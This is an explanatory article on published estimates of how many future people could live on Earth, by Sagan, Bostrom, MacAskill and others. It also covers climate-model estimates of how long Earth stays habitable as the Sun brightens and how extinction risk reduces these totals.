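# Estimates of how many people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable

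## How the main estimates are calculated

These estimates are rough calculations of how many people are still to be born if humanity never settles beyond Earth. The best-known totals are 500 trillion, from the astronomer Carl Sagan in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983); at least 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013); and 80 trillion, from the philosopher William MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Each total is an assumed population multiplied by a period of time and divided by an average lifespan, and none is a forecast. The totals differ mostly because MacAskill uses a period of a million years, Sagan ten million, and Bostrom a billion, which is roughly when a brightening Sun will make the planet too hot for people.

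Sagan made this calculation as part of an argument about nuclear war. He and four colleagues had just calculated that smoke and dust from burning cities would darken and chill the planet for months, and 40 biologists had concluded that nobody could rule out human extinction as a result. Before that, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit. Some people took the news calmly because extinction would mean only about ten times as many deaths. Sagan objected that this comparison leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

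Estimating the number of future people does not settle how much they matter morally. Bostrom lists the assumptions needed to give the number moral weight: that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. Someone who rejects the last assumption can accept Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people without drawing any moral conclusion from it. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed one such view in a posthumous paper (2017). On this view, an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for no one, so a generation that ended human history by choosing to have no children would do nothing wrong. Parfit thought the view deeply mistaken, but the disagreement is about ethics and does not depend on the size of the estimate.

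### The formula

All the estimates use the same formula, whether or not the author writes it out:

future lives = standing population × years ÷ length of a life

Future lives are the people yet to be born over the whole period. Multiplying the standing population (the number of people alive at one moment) by the number of years gives a total in life-years, where one life-year is one person living for one year. Dividing that total by the average lifespan gives the number of lives. For example, a population that stays at 8 billion for 1,000 years produces 8 trillion life-years, or 100 billion lives if each person lives to 80.

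The division works for a population that neither grows nor shrinks, because births then equal deaths. If lives last 80 years on average, one in 80 people dies each year, so a steady population of 8 billion has 100 million births a year. The average must be measured from birth and include children who die young. Today's population is not steady. Worldwide life expectancy is about 73 years, according to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, so 8 billion people would need about 110 million births a year to keep the population constant. The actual figure is about 140 million, because the population is still growing.

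Several authors don't divide by the average lifespan and instead count "lives per century", which often causes confusion. The number of people born in a century equals the standing population only if people live exactly 100 years. With 73-year lives, a steady population of 8 billion produces about 11 billion births a century, so using 8 billion undercounts by about a quarter. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about how many years Earth will stay habitable, which spans a factor of a thousand, but it explains why authors who seem to start from the same facts reach slightly different totals.

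If the population stays at its present size, the number of future people for each person now alive is the number of years remaining divided by the average lifespan, so the calculation doesn't require a population figure. For example, over ten million years, with lifespans of 100 years, there would be 100,000 future people for each person now alive.

The formula gives the number of potential lives, which is how many future lives there would be if humanity survived for the whole assumed period at the assumed population. The number of expected lives is the average number of future lives across all outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there are 100 trillion potential lives, and humanity is equally likely to last the whole period or die out at once, the expected number is 50 trillion, the average of 100 trillion and zero.

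### Nuclear war and the billion years

Sagan assumed a static population, an average lifetime "of the order of 100 years", and a future of ten million years, which he took to be typical for a successful species. He did not print the population, but 500 trillion comes out only with 5 billion people, a rounding up of the 4.7 billion or so alive in 1983:

5 billion × 10 million ÷ 100 = 500 trillion

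Sagan then wrote that the stakes are "one million times greater" for extinction than for a nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions. This is 500 trillion divided by 500 million. A factor of ten comes from killing all 5 billion living people instead of a tenth of them, and a factor of 100,000 comes from the generations after them. The ratio depends on the death toll assumed for the smaller war. It would be 2.5 million for a war with 200 million deaths, and about 450,000 for one with the 1.1 billion immediate deaths in a World Health Organization study that Sagan cites.

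The comparison assumes that a person who is never born counts as much as a person who dies in the war. It also assumes that the survivors of the smaller war rebuild and go on to have as many descendants as humanity would have had without it. If a war with hundreds of millions of deaths also shortened humanity's future or reduced the number of people born in it, the ratio would fall. Sagan introduced the figure cautiously, with the words "if we are required to calibrate extinction in numerical terms", and added losses that cannot be measured in numbers of people, such as culture, science, and the significance of our ancestors' lives.

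A year later, Parfit (1984) made the same point at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He asks the reader to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Counting only deaths, the difference between the first two outcomes is 99 times the difference between the last two. Parfit believed that most people also think the first difference is greater, but he held that the second is "very much greater" because killing everyone would end human history.

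Parfit's evidence was that the Earth "will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years", whereas civilization began only a few thousand years ago. He gives no population or lifespan in the passage, so writers who want to estimate the number of future lives have to supply both.

Parfit compares the whole of civilization's possible history to a day, in which what has happened so far would take up "only a fraction of a second". A day has 86,400 seconds, so if that history lasts a billion years, each second stands for about 11,600 years, and the comparison holds for any past shorter than that. Civilization's past takes up 0.86 seconds if it began 10,000 years ago, or about half a second if it began with the first cities, some 6,000 years ago. The 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* would take up 26 seconds, but Parfit was writing about civilization, not the species.

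He also thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction removes most of the happiness there could ever be. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Parfit, following the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. The number of future people matters a great deal to the utilitarians, but the second group could be content with a much smaller population, as long as it had a long future with the highest achievements still to come.

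Bostrom supplied the missing inputs in 2013. He took the billion years from Parfit and assumed that at least a billion people could live on Earth sustainably. That makes 10¹⁸ life-years, which Bostrom gives as at least 10¹⁶ lives "of normal duration", which implies 100 years per life. He uses the same conversion elsewhere in the article to turn 10⁵⁴ life-years into 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. With 73-year lives, the Earth total would be about 1.4 × 10¹⁶, so "at least 10¹⁶" would still hold with this shorter lifespan.

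The population is deliberately low, about an eighth of today's. With 8 billion people, the result would be 8 × 10¹⁶. Bostrom calls 10¹⁶ his most conservative estimate, but he is comparing it with totals that include space settlements and minds running on computers. Assuming a billion years is not cautious, because humanity could die out much sooner. The 10¹⁶ is a count of potential lives, though Bostrom later uses it as a lower bound on the expected loss.

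### A mammal's million years

Most of the more recent estimates start from a much shorter period, the million years or so that a typical mammal species lasts. In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), a technical report for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Toby Newberry observed that earlier figures such as Bostrom's concern how many people could exist, and instead estimated the expected number. For a humanity that stays on Earth, Newberry multiplied 10,000 centuries (a million years) by 11 billion lives per century to get 110 trillion, and rounded this to at least 100 trillion.

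The 11 billion is a United Nations projection of the number of people alive in 2100. Using it as the number of lives per century assumes that people live to 100. If they lived to 73, there would be 15 billion lives per century, and the total would be about 150 trillion. Newberry intends the 11 billion as a lower bound, and if this assumption is a mistake, it makes the estimate too low.

The report also shows how far the total moves when only the duration changes. Newberry's summary table rounds the population to 10¹⁰ lives per century and tries four ways of guessing how long humanity will last:

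- The age of *Homo sapiens* so far suggests a natural risk of extinction below 1 in 87,000 per year. Newberry rounds the resulting lifespan to 1,000 centuries, which gives 10¹³ lives.
- Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, have lasted about 970,000 years per species on average. That is roughly 10,000 centuries, or 10¹⁴ lives.
- Mammal species last between one and ten million years. Newberry uses the bottom of the range, so the total is again 10¹⁴.
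- Mass extinctions come once in 30 to 100 million years. Here Newberry uses the top of the range, a million centuries, and gets 10¹⁶.

The last of these equals Bostrom's total because it combines a tenth of the time with ten times the population. A fifth row for Earth gives 10¹⁸ lives, but it counts minds running on computers, so it does not belong with the others.

Our World in Data's *The future is vast* (2022) has the fullest working of any of these estimates. It subtracts the past, which the other million-year calculations do not clearly do. If humanity gets a million years and has used 200,000 of them, 800,000 remain. The population settles at 11 billion and the average life rises to 88 years:

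11 billion × 800,000 ÷ 88 = 100 trillion

The article also gives totals for other inputs. A population 50% larger gives 150 trillion births, and a population of one billion gives 9.1 trillion. If people remain for the billion years that Earth might stay habitable, the total is 125 quadrillion (1.25 × 10¹⁷). That is 12.5 times Bostrom's figure for the same period, because the population is eleven times as large and each life is shorter.

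MacAskill's 80 trillion, published a few months later, assumes that humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, around a million years, and that the population stays at its current size of about 8 billion. He does not state the length of a life. There are two ways to arrive at his total:

- 8 billion × 1,000,000 years ÷ 100 years = 80 trillion
- 8 billion × 700,000 years ÷ 70 years = 80 trillion

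The first calculation places the whole million years in the future and uses a lifespan of 100 years. The second subtracts the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has already existed and uses a lifespan of 70 years, which is close to today's. The results agree only because the second calculation's time span and lifespan are both 30% lower. With one input from each calculation, the total would be 114 trillion people for a million years of 70-year lives, or 56 trillion for 700,000 years of 100-year lives.

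MacAskill probably used the first method. In a note in What We Owe The Future, he calculates that a tenth of the present population, 775 million people, would live a total of 775 trillion years over a full million years, with nothing deducted for the past. Multiplying by ten for the whole population and dividing by 100 years per life gives 77.5 trillion people, which rounds to 80 trillion. (In the same note, he mistakenly describes 775 trillion as about 0.5% of the 3.7 trillion years that people have lived so far, when 3.7 trillion is about 0.5% of 775 trillion.) His statement that future people would outnumber the living by ten thousand to one also fits this method, since a million years contains ten thousand centuries.

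In MacAskill's second, much larger scenario, people survive until the Earth is no longer habitable, hundreds of millions of years from now. There would then be "a million future people for every person alive today". By the shortcut, that ratio corresponds to 100 million years if each person lives for 100 years. The 500 million years he uses elsewhere in the chapter would give five million to one, so the quoted figure is best read as a round number on the low side.

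The chapter illustrates the longer period with a diagram in which each small figure represents 10 billion people. MacAskill rounds the present population up to 10 billion, so each century gets one figure. Five hundred million years is five million centuries, so the full diagram would have five million figures, representing 5 × 10¹⁶ people. MacAskill shows only part of it and says the full version would fill twenty thousand pages. Without the rounding, a population of 8 billion would give 4 × 10¹⁶ people.

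The million-year totals of 80, 100 and 110 trillion come from largely the same calculation, so their similarity does little to confirm them. All three sources cite the philosopher Toby Ord for the figure of a million years, and both Newberry and Our World in Data thank MacAskill for comments on their drafts. If the mammal comparison is a poor guide to how long people will last, all three totals are wrong.

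### People who have lived so far

For scale, MacAskill compares the number of future people with the number ever born, which he gives in his notes as 117 billion, a figure from the demographers Toshiko Kaneda and Carl Haub. Their 2022 update, Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, has the same rounded total and puts the share alive that year at 6.8%.

Kaneda and Haub begin with two people in 190,000 BCE, estimate the population at a series of later dates, assume steady growth between them, and apply a birth rate to each interval. More than 99% of the period has no demographic data. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* describes a similar method, which applies the formula for future lives to the past. It adds up the life-years in each period and divides by life expectancy at the time. This gives 93 billion people when applied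 to an older set of Haub's data, which starts only 50,000 years ago. A cruder way of averaging the same data, devised by school pupils, gives more than 140 billion.

The weakest input is the birth rate. Kaneda and Haub use 60 births a year per 1,000 people from 2 CE to 1750 and 80 for earlier periods. In a population of constant size, a rate of 80 means an average life of 12.5 years. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) found no evidence that any population had such short lives for long. Census records from Roman Egypt suggest a life expectancy of 20 to 25 years, and studies of recent hunter-gatherers suggest about 30. Using 24 years for farming peoples and 30 for foragers lowers the total to 66 billion, with a likely range of 55 to 82 billion. Kaneda and Haub suspect that their total is too low, because assuming steady growth between their dates may understate how many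 people were alive in prehistory. The objection about birth rates seems stronger because records support it.

The difference between 66 billion and 117 billion hardly matters for comparison with the future, since MacAskill's 80 trillion is about 1,200 times the first figure and nearly 700 times the second. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ people are still to come, and Parfit's day is counted in people instead of years, the 117 billion born so far would take up about one second.

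The table's last column uses 117 billion. Newberry's rows are estimates of expected lives under each assumption about duration, and the other totals are potential lives.

| Estimate | Standing population | Years | Length of a life | Future lives | Future lives per person born so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan, 1983 | 5 billion (implied) | 10 million | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4,300 |
| Parfit, 1984 | none given | at least 1 billion | none given | no count | – |
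| Bostrom, 2013 | at least 1 billion | 1 billion | 100 (implied) | at least 10¹⁶ | 85,000 |
| Newberry, 2021: main estimate | 11 billion | 1 million | 100 (implied) | at least 10¹⁴ | 850 |
| Newberry: age of *Homo sapiens* | 10 billion | 100,000 | 100 (implied) | 10¹³ | 85 |
| Newberry: hominins or mammals | 10 billion | 1 million | 100 (implied) | 10¹⁴ | 850 |
| Newberry: mass extinctions | 10 billion | 100 million | 100 (implied) | 10¹⁶ | 85,000 |
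| Our World in Data, 2022: typical mammal | 11 billion | 800,000 | 88 | 10¹⁴ | 850 |
| Our World in Data: habitable Earth | 11 billion | 1 billion | 88 | 1.25 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 million |
| MacAskill, 2022: typical mammal | 8 billion | 1 million (or 700,000) | 100 (or 70), implied | 8 × 10¹³ | 680 |
| MacAskill: diagram | 10 billion (rounded up) | 500 million | 100 (implied) | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 430,000 |

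## How long Earth will stay habitable for people

The Sun will start to swell into a red giant in about five billion years and should engulf the Earth about 7.5 billion years from now. Earth will become uninhabitable for people long before that, because the Sun is already slowly getting brighter. Estimates of how long Earth can continue to support people range from 100 million to about 1.8 billion years. They vary partly because climate models give different results and partly because "uninhabitable" can mean uninhabitable for trees, people, complex life in general, or microbes.

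### What a brighter Sun does

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium, which makes its core denser. A denser core fuses hydrogen faster, so the Sun gets brighter as it ages. It has brightened by about 30% since the Earth formed, according to *Life span of the biosphere* (Lovelock and Whitfield, 1982). The formula for future sunlight in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) gives 9% more than today in a billion years and 20% more in two billion.

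A slow chemical cycle offsets some of the warming from the brightening Sun. Volcanoes emit carbon dioxide, a greenhouse gas. Some of the gas dissolves in rain, which reacts with silicate rocks and washes the products into the sea. Marine organisms build shells from them, the shells settle on the seafloor as limestone, and the movement of tectonic plates drags the limestone into the mantle, where heat releases the carbon dioxide again. Rocks weather faster in a warmer climate, so a brighter Sun leaves less carbon dioxide in the air, which weakens the greenhouse effect and cools the planet. This adjustment takes around half a million years, far too slow to help with present-day climate change but fast compared with changes in the Sun.

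Plants need that carbon dioxide. Most of them, including most trees and many food crops, use C3 photosynthesis, which is traditionally estimated to require at least 150 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. The air now contains about 420 ppm. C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, concentrate the gas inside their leaves and can live on 10 ppm or less. As plants starve, oxygen declines too, because photosynthesis replenishes it.

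Heat kills people directly when the air is too hot and humid for evaporating sweat to cool the body. The usual measure of this danger is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in a given air mass. Farnsworth (2023), in *How the age of mammals could end*, puts the danger point at 35 °C, but notes recent research suggesting it could be as low as 31.5 °C. Six hours in such conditions could kill someone sitting wet in the shade with a fan.

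Earth loses its oceans last. In a hot enough climate, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Once the water is gone, weathering stops removing carbon dioxide from the air, so carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up and Earth becomes like Venus.

However, the heat might become unbearable before plants starve. If weathering speeds up a lot with temperature, the Earth stays cool and plants run out of carbon dioxide, but if it speeds up only a little, plants keep their carbon dioxide and everything eventually overheats. Much of the disagreement between the estimates is about how much weathering speeds up.

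### How long plants could last

Lovelock and Whitfield argued that carbon dioxide was already close to its lower limit, so the carbon cycle could provide little more cooling. *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (Caldeira and Kasting, 1992) recounts that in their model carbon dioxide falls below 150 ppm in only 100 million years, which Lovelock and Whitfield took to be the end of the whole biosphere. Two years after Lovelock and Whitfield's estimate, Parfit assumed a billion years, ten times as long.

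Caldeira and Kasting modeled the greenhouse effect more accurately and included C4 plants. They concluded that a biosphere of C4 plants could survive for another 900 million years if carbon dioxide is the limiting factor, or 1.5 billion years if temperature is. In their model, C3 plants would disappear after about 500 million years, so forests would benefit little from the longer estimates.

In *Biotic feedback extends the life span of the biosphere* (2001), Lenton and von Bloh corrected how earlier models treated the effect of plants on weathering. Roots and soil organisms break up rock, and field experiments suggested that life on land speeds up weathering at least tenfold, while the earlier models had assumed a factor of 1.56. With a stronger effect, a decline in plant growth slows weathering more, which leaves more carbon dioxide in the air for the remaining plants. This correction extended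 the biosphere's estimated remaining life to as much as 1.2 billion years.

The lower end of the range is 800 million years because plants may cool the planet so strongly that, if they died out, Earth could be too hot for them to return. By then, a pulse of less than 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, similar to what fossil fuels may add over the next few centuries, could cause an irreversible collapse, compared with about 24,000 ppm today.

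All these models assumed that weathering is very sensitive to temperature. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) questioned this in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*. Most earlier work assumed that the weathering rate multiplies by about 2.7 for each 10 to 20 °C of warming, but recent data suggest that this takes 30 to 40 °C. When Graham and colleagues ran their model with Caldeira and Kasting's sensitivity, land plants died from lack of carbon dioxide after 1.3 billion years. With the weaker sensitivity, carbon dioxide stopped falling after about 1.1 billion years and began to rise, and plants survived until heat killed them after 1.8 billion years.

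That result depends on a generous heat limit of 65 °C, based on a grass that grows in geothermal soil. The grass can withstand such temperatures around its roots for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a virus-infected fungus. Using the traditional limit of 50 °C shortens the estimate by a few hundred million years. C3 plants, which include most trees and many crops, still died out after 500 million years in the first run and 800 million in the second, so the estimated date of their extinction has changed little since 1992.

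Haqq-Misra and Wolf replaced the simple climate models behind this work with a three-dimensional one, which represents clouds, ice and differences between regions. It showed that the simple models had exaggerated the warming from a brighter Sun. They did not model weathering itself, but calculated what happens in two extreme cases:

- If weathering holds the temperature at today's level, carbon dioxide falls to 10 ppm in 1.35 billion years and to 1 ppm in 1.84 billion.
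- If carbon dioxide stays at today's level, the average surface temperature reaches 50 °C in 1.68 billion years and 65 °C in 1.87 billion.

The real climate would probably fall in between. Haqq-Misra and Wolf tentatively set the minimum carbon dioxide level for plants at 1 ppm, because cacti and agaves recycle carbon dioxide inside their tissues and some water plants can use dissolved bicarbonate instead. Neither group would replace maize as a food crop, so their maximum of about 1.8 billion years is a limit for some vegetation and very optimistic for people. It could also be too long for plants, since in another three-dimensional model, from 2013, a runaway greenhouse starts to boil away the oceans after 1.1 billion years.

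### How long people could last

The best-known estimate for humans comes from *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun* (Wolf and Toon, 2015), which used an earlier version of the same three-dimensional model. With up to 10% more sunlight, Earth warms steadily and its average temperature stays below 37 °C, compared with 15 °C today. At 12.5% more, the average jumps above 57 °C because hot, humid air absorbs more sunlight near the ground and stops rising and carrying heat away. Serious water loss begins only at 19% more sunlight, about 2.1 billion years from now.

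Wolf and Toon estimate that Earth will become uninhabitable for humans in about 1.3 billion years, based on the limits of the human body. By Haqq-Misra and Wolf's formula, sunlight will then be 12.5% stronger than today. The date is less certain than it seems because the jump in temperature comes later in the 2026 version of the model, where the average temperature is still 36 °C after 1.5 billion years, when sunlight is 14% stronger. Wolf and Toon also kept carbon dioxide near its present level. If weathering removes it instead, dangerous heat will come later, but food will run short sooner.

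People may run out of oxygen before either. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of the Earth's chemistry about 400,000 times with different settings, beginning each simulation 600 million years in the past. They kept the 4,787 runs that reached roughly today's air, oceans and temperature, and extended those into the future. On average, oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years, give or take 140 million, and then collapsed. When they kept the Sun's brightness constant, the long-term decline disappeared.

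The 1% threshold suits the paper's purpose, the search for life on other planets, but nobody could breathe such air. Even at 10% of today's level, which the model reaches after 1.05 billion years, the air would be only about 2% oxygen. The air must therefore become unbreathable earlier, though perhaps not by much, since the final collapse in oxygen is fast. The result also depends on carbon dioxide running out, which Ozaki and Reinhard considered largely undisputed. Graham and colleagues have since disputed it, but their model holds oxygen at 21%, so it can't show whether longer-lived plants would keep the air breathable.

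The shortest recent estimate depends more on geography. In about 250 million years, the continents should merge into a supercontinent, Pangea Ultima. Farnsworth and colleagues modelled its climate and calculated how much of the land mammals could live on, compared with about two-thirds today. Moving the continents together near the equator reduces the share to 54%. A Sun 2.5% brighter reduces it further to a quarter, and more carbon dioxide from volcanoes reduces it to between 8% and 16%.

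This model has carbon dioxide rising to about 600 ppm over a period in which Lovelock and Whitfield expected it to fall below 150 ppm. The older models treat the Earth as a single point with an average temperature, so they leave out the positions of the continents. Scientific American's *Pangaea Ultima, the Next Supercontinent, May Doom Mammals to Far-Future Extinction* explains that volcanoes are more active on a supercontinent and that its interior is too dry for much weathering. Hannah Davies, a geologist quoted in the article who was not involved in the research, thinks some mammals might survive. She adds that the continents could instead gather around the North Pole, where the climate would be cooler.

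Even in the worst case, Earth is unlikely to become uninhabitable for people in 250 million years. The 8 percent of land that would remain habitable covers about 12 million square kilometres, more than the area of Canada, and supercontinents eventually break up. Bostrom's billion people would live there at about 80 per square kilometre, which is not crowded, though the land might not produce enough food for them.

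Microbes will outlast all other life, but their survival has no bearing on the number of future people. Von Bloh (2008), in *Climate change 2*, expected them to die of carbon dioxide starvation in about 1.6 billion years, while a 2013 estimate puts their survival at up to 2.8 billion years in refuges such as caves and mountains.

| Who or what dies out | Years from now | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| C3 plants (most trees, many crops) | 100 million (Lovelock and Whitfield); 500 million (Caldeira and Kasting); 500 to 800 million (Graham and colleagues) | Too little carbon dioxide |
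| Humans without protection | 250 million, on most land (Farnsworth); 1.3 billion (Wolf and Toon) | Heat |
| Humans without protection | Somewhat under 1.05 billion (implied by Ozaki and Reinhard) | Too little oxygen |
| Complex life | 0.8 to 1.2 billion (Lenton and von Bloh); 1.35 to 1.87 billion, for plants (Haqq-Misra and Wolf) | Heat or too little carbon dioxide |
| Microbes | 1.6 billion (Von Bloh); up to 2.8 billion (2013 estimate) | Too little carbon dioxide, or heat |

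### Why MacAskill chose 500 million years

MacAskill quotes the 1.3 billion year estimate in the notes to What We Owe The Future, but he prefers "perhaps five hundred million" as a cautious figure. Scientists disagree about when plants will run out of carbon dioxide or the oceans will evaporate, and about which of these will make Earth uninhabitable for people. One possibility he considers is the loss of C3 plants, for which he cites Caldeira and Kasting's estimate of 500 million years.

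He then cites Lenton and von Bloh as extending this deadline to 800 million years or more. Their figure isn't quite comparable, because their model lets plants live on as little as 10 ppm of CO2, the limit for C4 plants. It should be compared with Caldeira and Kasting's 900 million years. The 500 million years is still a sensible choice for people who depend on forests and on crops like wheat and rice. It would be too short for people who could live on maize, and possibly too long for a large population on a supercontinent.

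### Technology and evolution

All these dates assume that people do nothing to intervene. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention putting reflective particles in the stratosphere, building sunshades in space and, much more ambitiously, moving the Earth to a wider orbit. Carbon dioxide starvation looks like the easiest threat to prevent. Graham and colleagues use a figure of about 330 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from volcanoes, and people now emit more than a hundred times as much from fossil fuels. A future civilisation could produce carbon dioxide by roasting limestone, as cement works do, but the added gas would warm the planet, so people would also need to shade it from the Sun.

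Evolution is harder to rely on. Mammals have adapted to greater cold over their history, but their upper temperature limit has stayed much the same, according to the University of Bristol's *New research reveals extreme heat likely to wipe out humans and mammals* (2023). But hundreds of millions of years is about as long as mammals have existed, and any descendants alive at the end of such a period may not be biologically human. An estimate that covers the whole habitable span has to count them as people.

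### Bostrom's total with other habitable spans

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years amount to ten million births a year, so the total for any other habitable span is easy to work out:

| Habitable span | Basis | Future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | C3 plants starve (Lovelock and Whitfield's model) | 10¹⁵ |
| 250 million years | Next supercontinent | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 500 million years | MacAskill's cautious figure | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
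| 1 billion years | Parfit's assumption, used by Bostrom | 10¹⁶ |
| 1.3 billion years | Too hot for humans (Wolf and Toon) | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1.8 billion years | Last vegetation (Haqq-Misra and Wolf) | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |

Estimates from four decades of research change the total by a factor of 18 at most, and by less than four if the 1982 estimate and the supercontinent estimate are left out. Replacing a billion years with the million years a typical mammal species lasts reduces the total by a factor of 1,000. Even the smallest total in the table is twice Sagan's and more than twelve times MacAskill's.

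These totals assume that a billion people can live on Earth until it becomes uninhabitable, but a habitable Earth might support fewer. If a billion people lived on Earth until the supercontinent formed, and only 100 million for the remaining 750 million of Parfit's billion years, there would be 3.25 × 10¹⁵ future lives, about a third of Bostrom's figure.

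## How long humanity might last, and what that does to the total

Humanity could die out long before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Sagan, Newberry and MacAskill all estimate how long humanity will last from how long other species have lasted. Another approach is to estimate the probability of extinction in each century and use it to calculate the average number of future lives. The result can range from a few billion lives to more than 10¹⁵, depending on the probability.

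### How long other species have lasted

In the notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill cites Lawton and May (1995), Barnosky and colleagues (2011), and Proença and Pereira (2013) for the figure of a million years. Biologists usually express such findings as extinctions per million species-years. A rate of one means a species lasts a million years on average, and a rate of two means it lasts half a million.

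*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects several of these estimates. The highest rate for mammals, 1.8, comes from Barnosky and colleagues and implies an average species lifespan of about 560,000 years. The table converts the estimates into future lives using MacAskill's figure of 8 billion lives per century, and adds Sagan's ten million years for comparison.

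| Comparison group | Extinctions per million species-years | Typical duration | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals, highest fossil estimate | 1.8 | 560,000 years | 44 trillion |
| Hominins, fossil record as found | – | 620,000 years | 50 trillion |
| Hominins, corrected for gaps in the record | – | 970,000 years | 78 trillion |
| Mammals of the last 66 million years | 0.4 | 2.5 million years | 200 trillion |
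| Primates, from genetic family trees | 0.22 to 0.36 | 2.8 to 4.6 million years | 220 to 370 trillion |
| Sagan's "successful" species | – | 10 million years | 800 trillion |
| Mammals, from genetic family trees | 0.023 | 43 million years | 3,500 trillion |

Other biologists have criticised the genetic method behind the longest duration. Even without that row, the totals differ by a factor of 18, so comparing humanity to "a typical mammal" gives a much less precise estimate than the single figure of a million years suggests.

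There are few hominin species to compare, and they lasted for different lengths of time. *Homo habilis* lasted about 700,000 years and *Homo erectus* more than 1.7 million. Newberry doubts that hominins are a better guide than mammals in general, because our own species helped drive several of them to extinction.

Sagan's ten million years is at the top of Newberry's range for mammals. There is some reason to expect people to outlast a typical mammal, because they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, and these traits protect a species. Large bodies and long generations sometimes make extinction more likely. A species can also disappear from the fossil record by evolving into another one instead of dying out.

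None of these species could build nuclear weapons or track asteroids, so the benchmark leaves out both the dangers and the defences that people have created.

### Whether humanity's age matters

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. If a typical species lasts a million years, subtracting that age leaves 700,000. Our World in Data also subtracts the years already used, and Toby Ord has compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old with a life expectancy of eighty. The online post *If a typical mammalian species survives for ~1 million years* questions the comparison, because species don't seem to become frailer with age as people do.

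A species with a one in a million chance of dying out each year lasts a million years on average. If it survives the first 300,000 years, its yearly risk is still one in a million, so it can expect another million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that a constant risk fits the fossil record well for many kinds of organism. If the risk is constant for humans too, Our World in Data shouldn't subtract the time we have already existed, and its estimate of future people rises from 100 trillion to 125 trillion.

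A constant risk also makes the average a poor prediction for any one species. A species with an average of a million years left has a 10% chance of going extinct within about 105,000 years and a 5% chance of lasting more than three million. The 970,000 years for hominins is a median, so under constant risk the average would be about 1.4 million years.

### An upper limit on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead estimated the risk of extinction from how long humanity has already survived. They considered only natural causes, such as asteroids, volcanoes and unknown hazards that people have always faced. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), so a high risk would make humanity's survival to date very unlikely.

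They started with a cautious 200,000 years for the age of the species. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million, so they regard a higher risk as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, which makes higher risks unlikely but doesn't exclude them. If the species is dated from Moroccan fossils about 315,000 years old, these upper limits fall to 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. Counting the two million years of the genus *Homo* lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

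These are upper limits, so the true risk could be far lower. Newberry's lowest total for Earth, 10¹³ lives, comes from using the limit of 1 in 87,000 as the actual risk, so it's closer to a minimum for natural causes than to a best guess.

One objection is that only a species that had survived long enough to develop science could do this calculation, so it would find a long history of survival behind it even if the natural risk were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this and found that the limits rise by less than a factor of two if science depends on a lucky step that could happen at any time. This is because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early and would find only a short history of survival.

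The limits fail only if science almost always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

The calculation can't put an upper limit on the risk from dangers that people have created recently. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower odds would mean a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the highest limit on the natural risk.

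### From potential lives to expected lives

The extinction risk per century is the probability that humanity dies out in a given century, if it has survived until then. Suppose that this risk is always r, and that each century humanity survives adds B lives. The first century adds B(1 − r) expected lives, the second adds B(1 − r)², and so on. Over a long period the sum approaches:

expected lives = B(1 − r) ÷ r

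If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected number of future lives equals four centuries of lives. At 1% it equals 99 centuries of lives, and at 0.1% it equals 999.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied this formula to the best-known totals:

| Potential lives | Expected lives at 20% risk per century | At 1% | At 0.1% |
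|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| MacAskill's diagram: 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| 10 billion lives per century for a million years: 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |

Bostrom's estimate falls from ten thousand trillion people to four billion, about half the number alive today. The last two rows are identical, although one period is 500 times as long as the other, because at these levels of risk humanity almost never survives until near the end of either. How long Earth stays habitable therefore makes no difference. A habitable span of a billion years would matter much only if the risk were around one in ten million per century.

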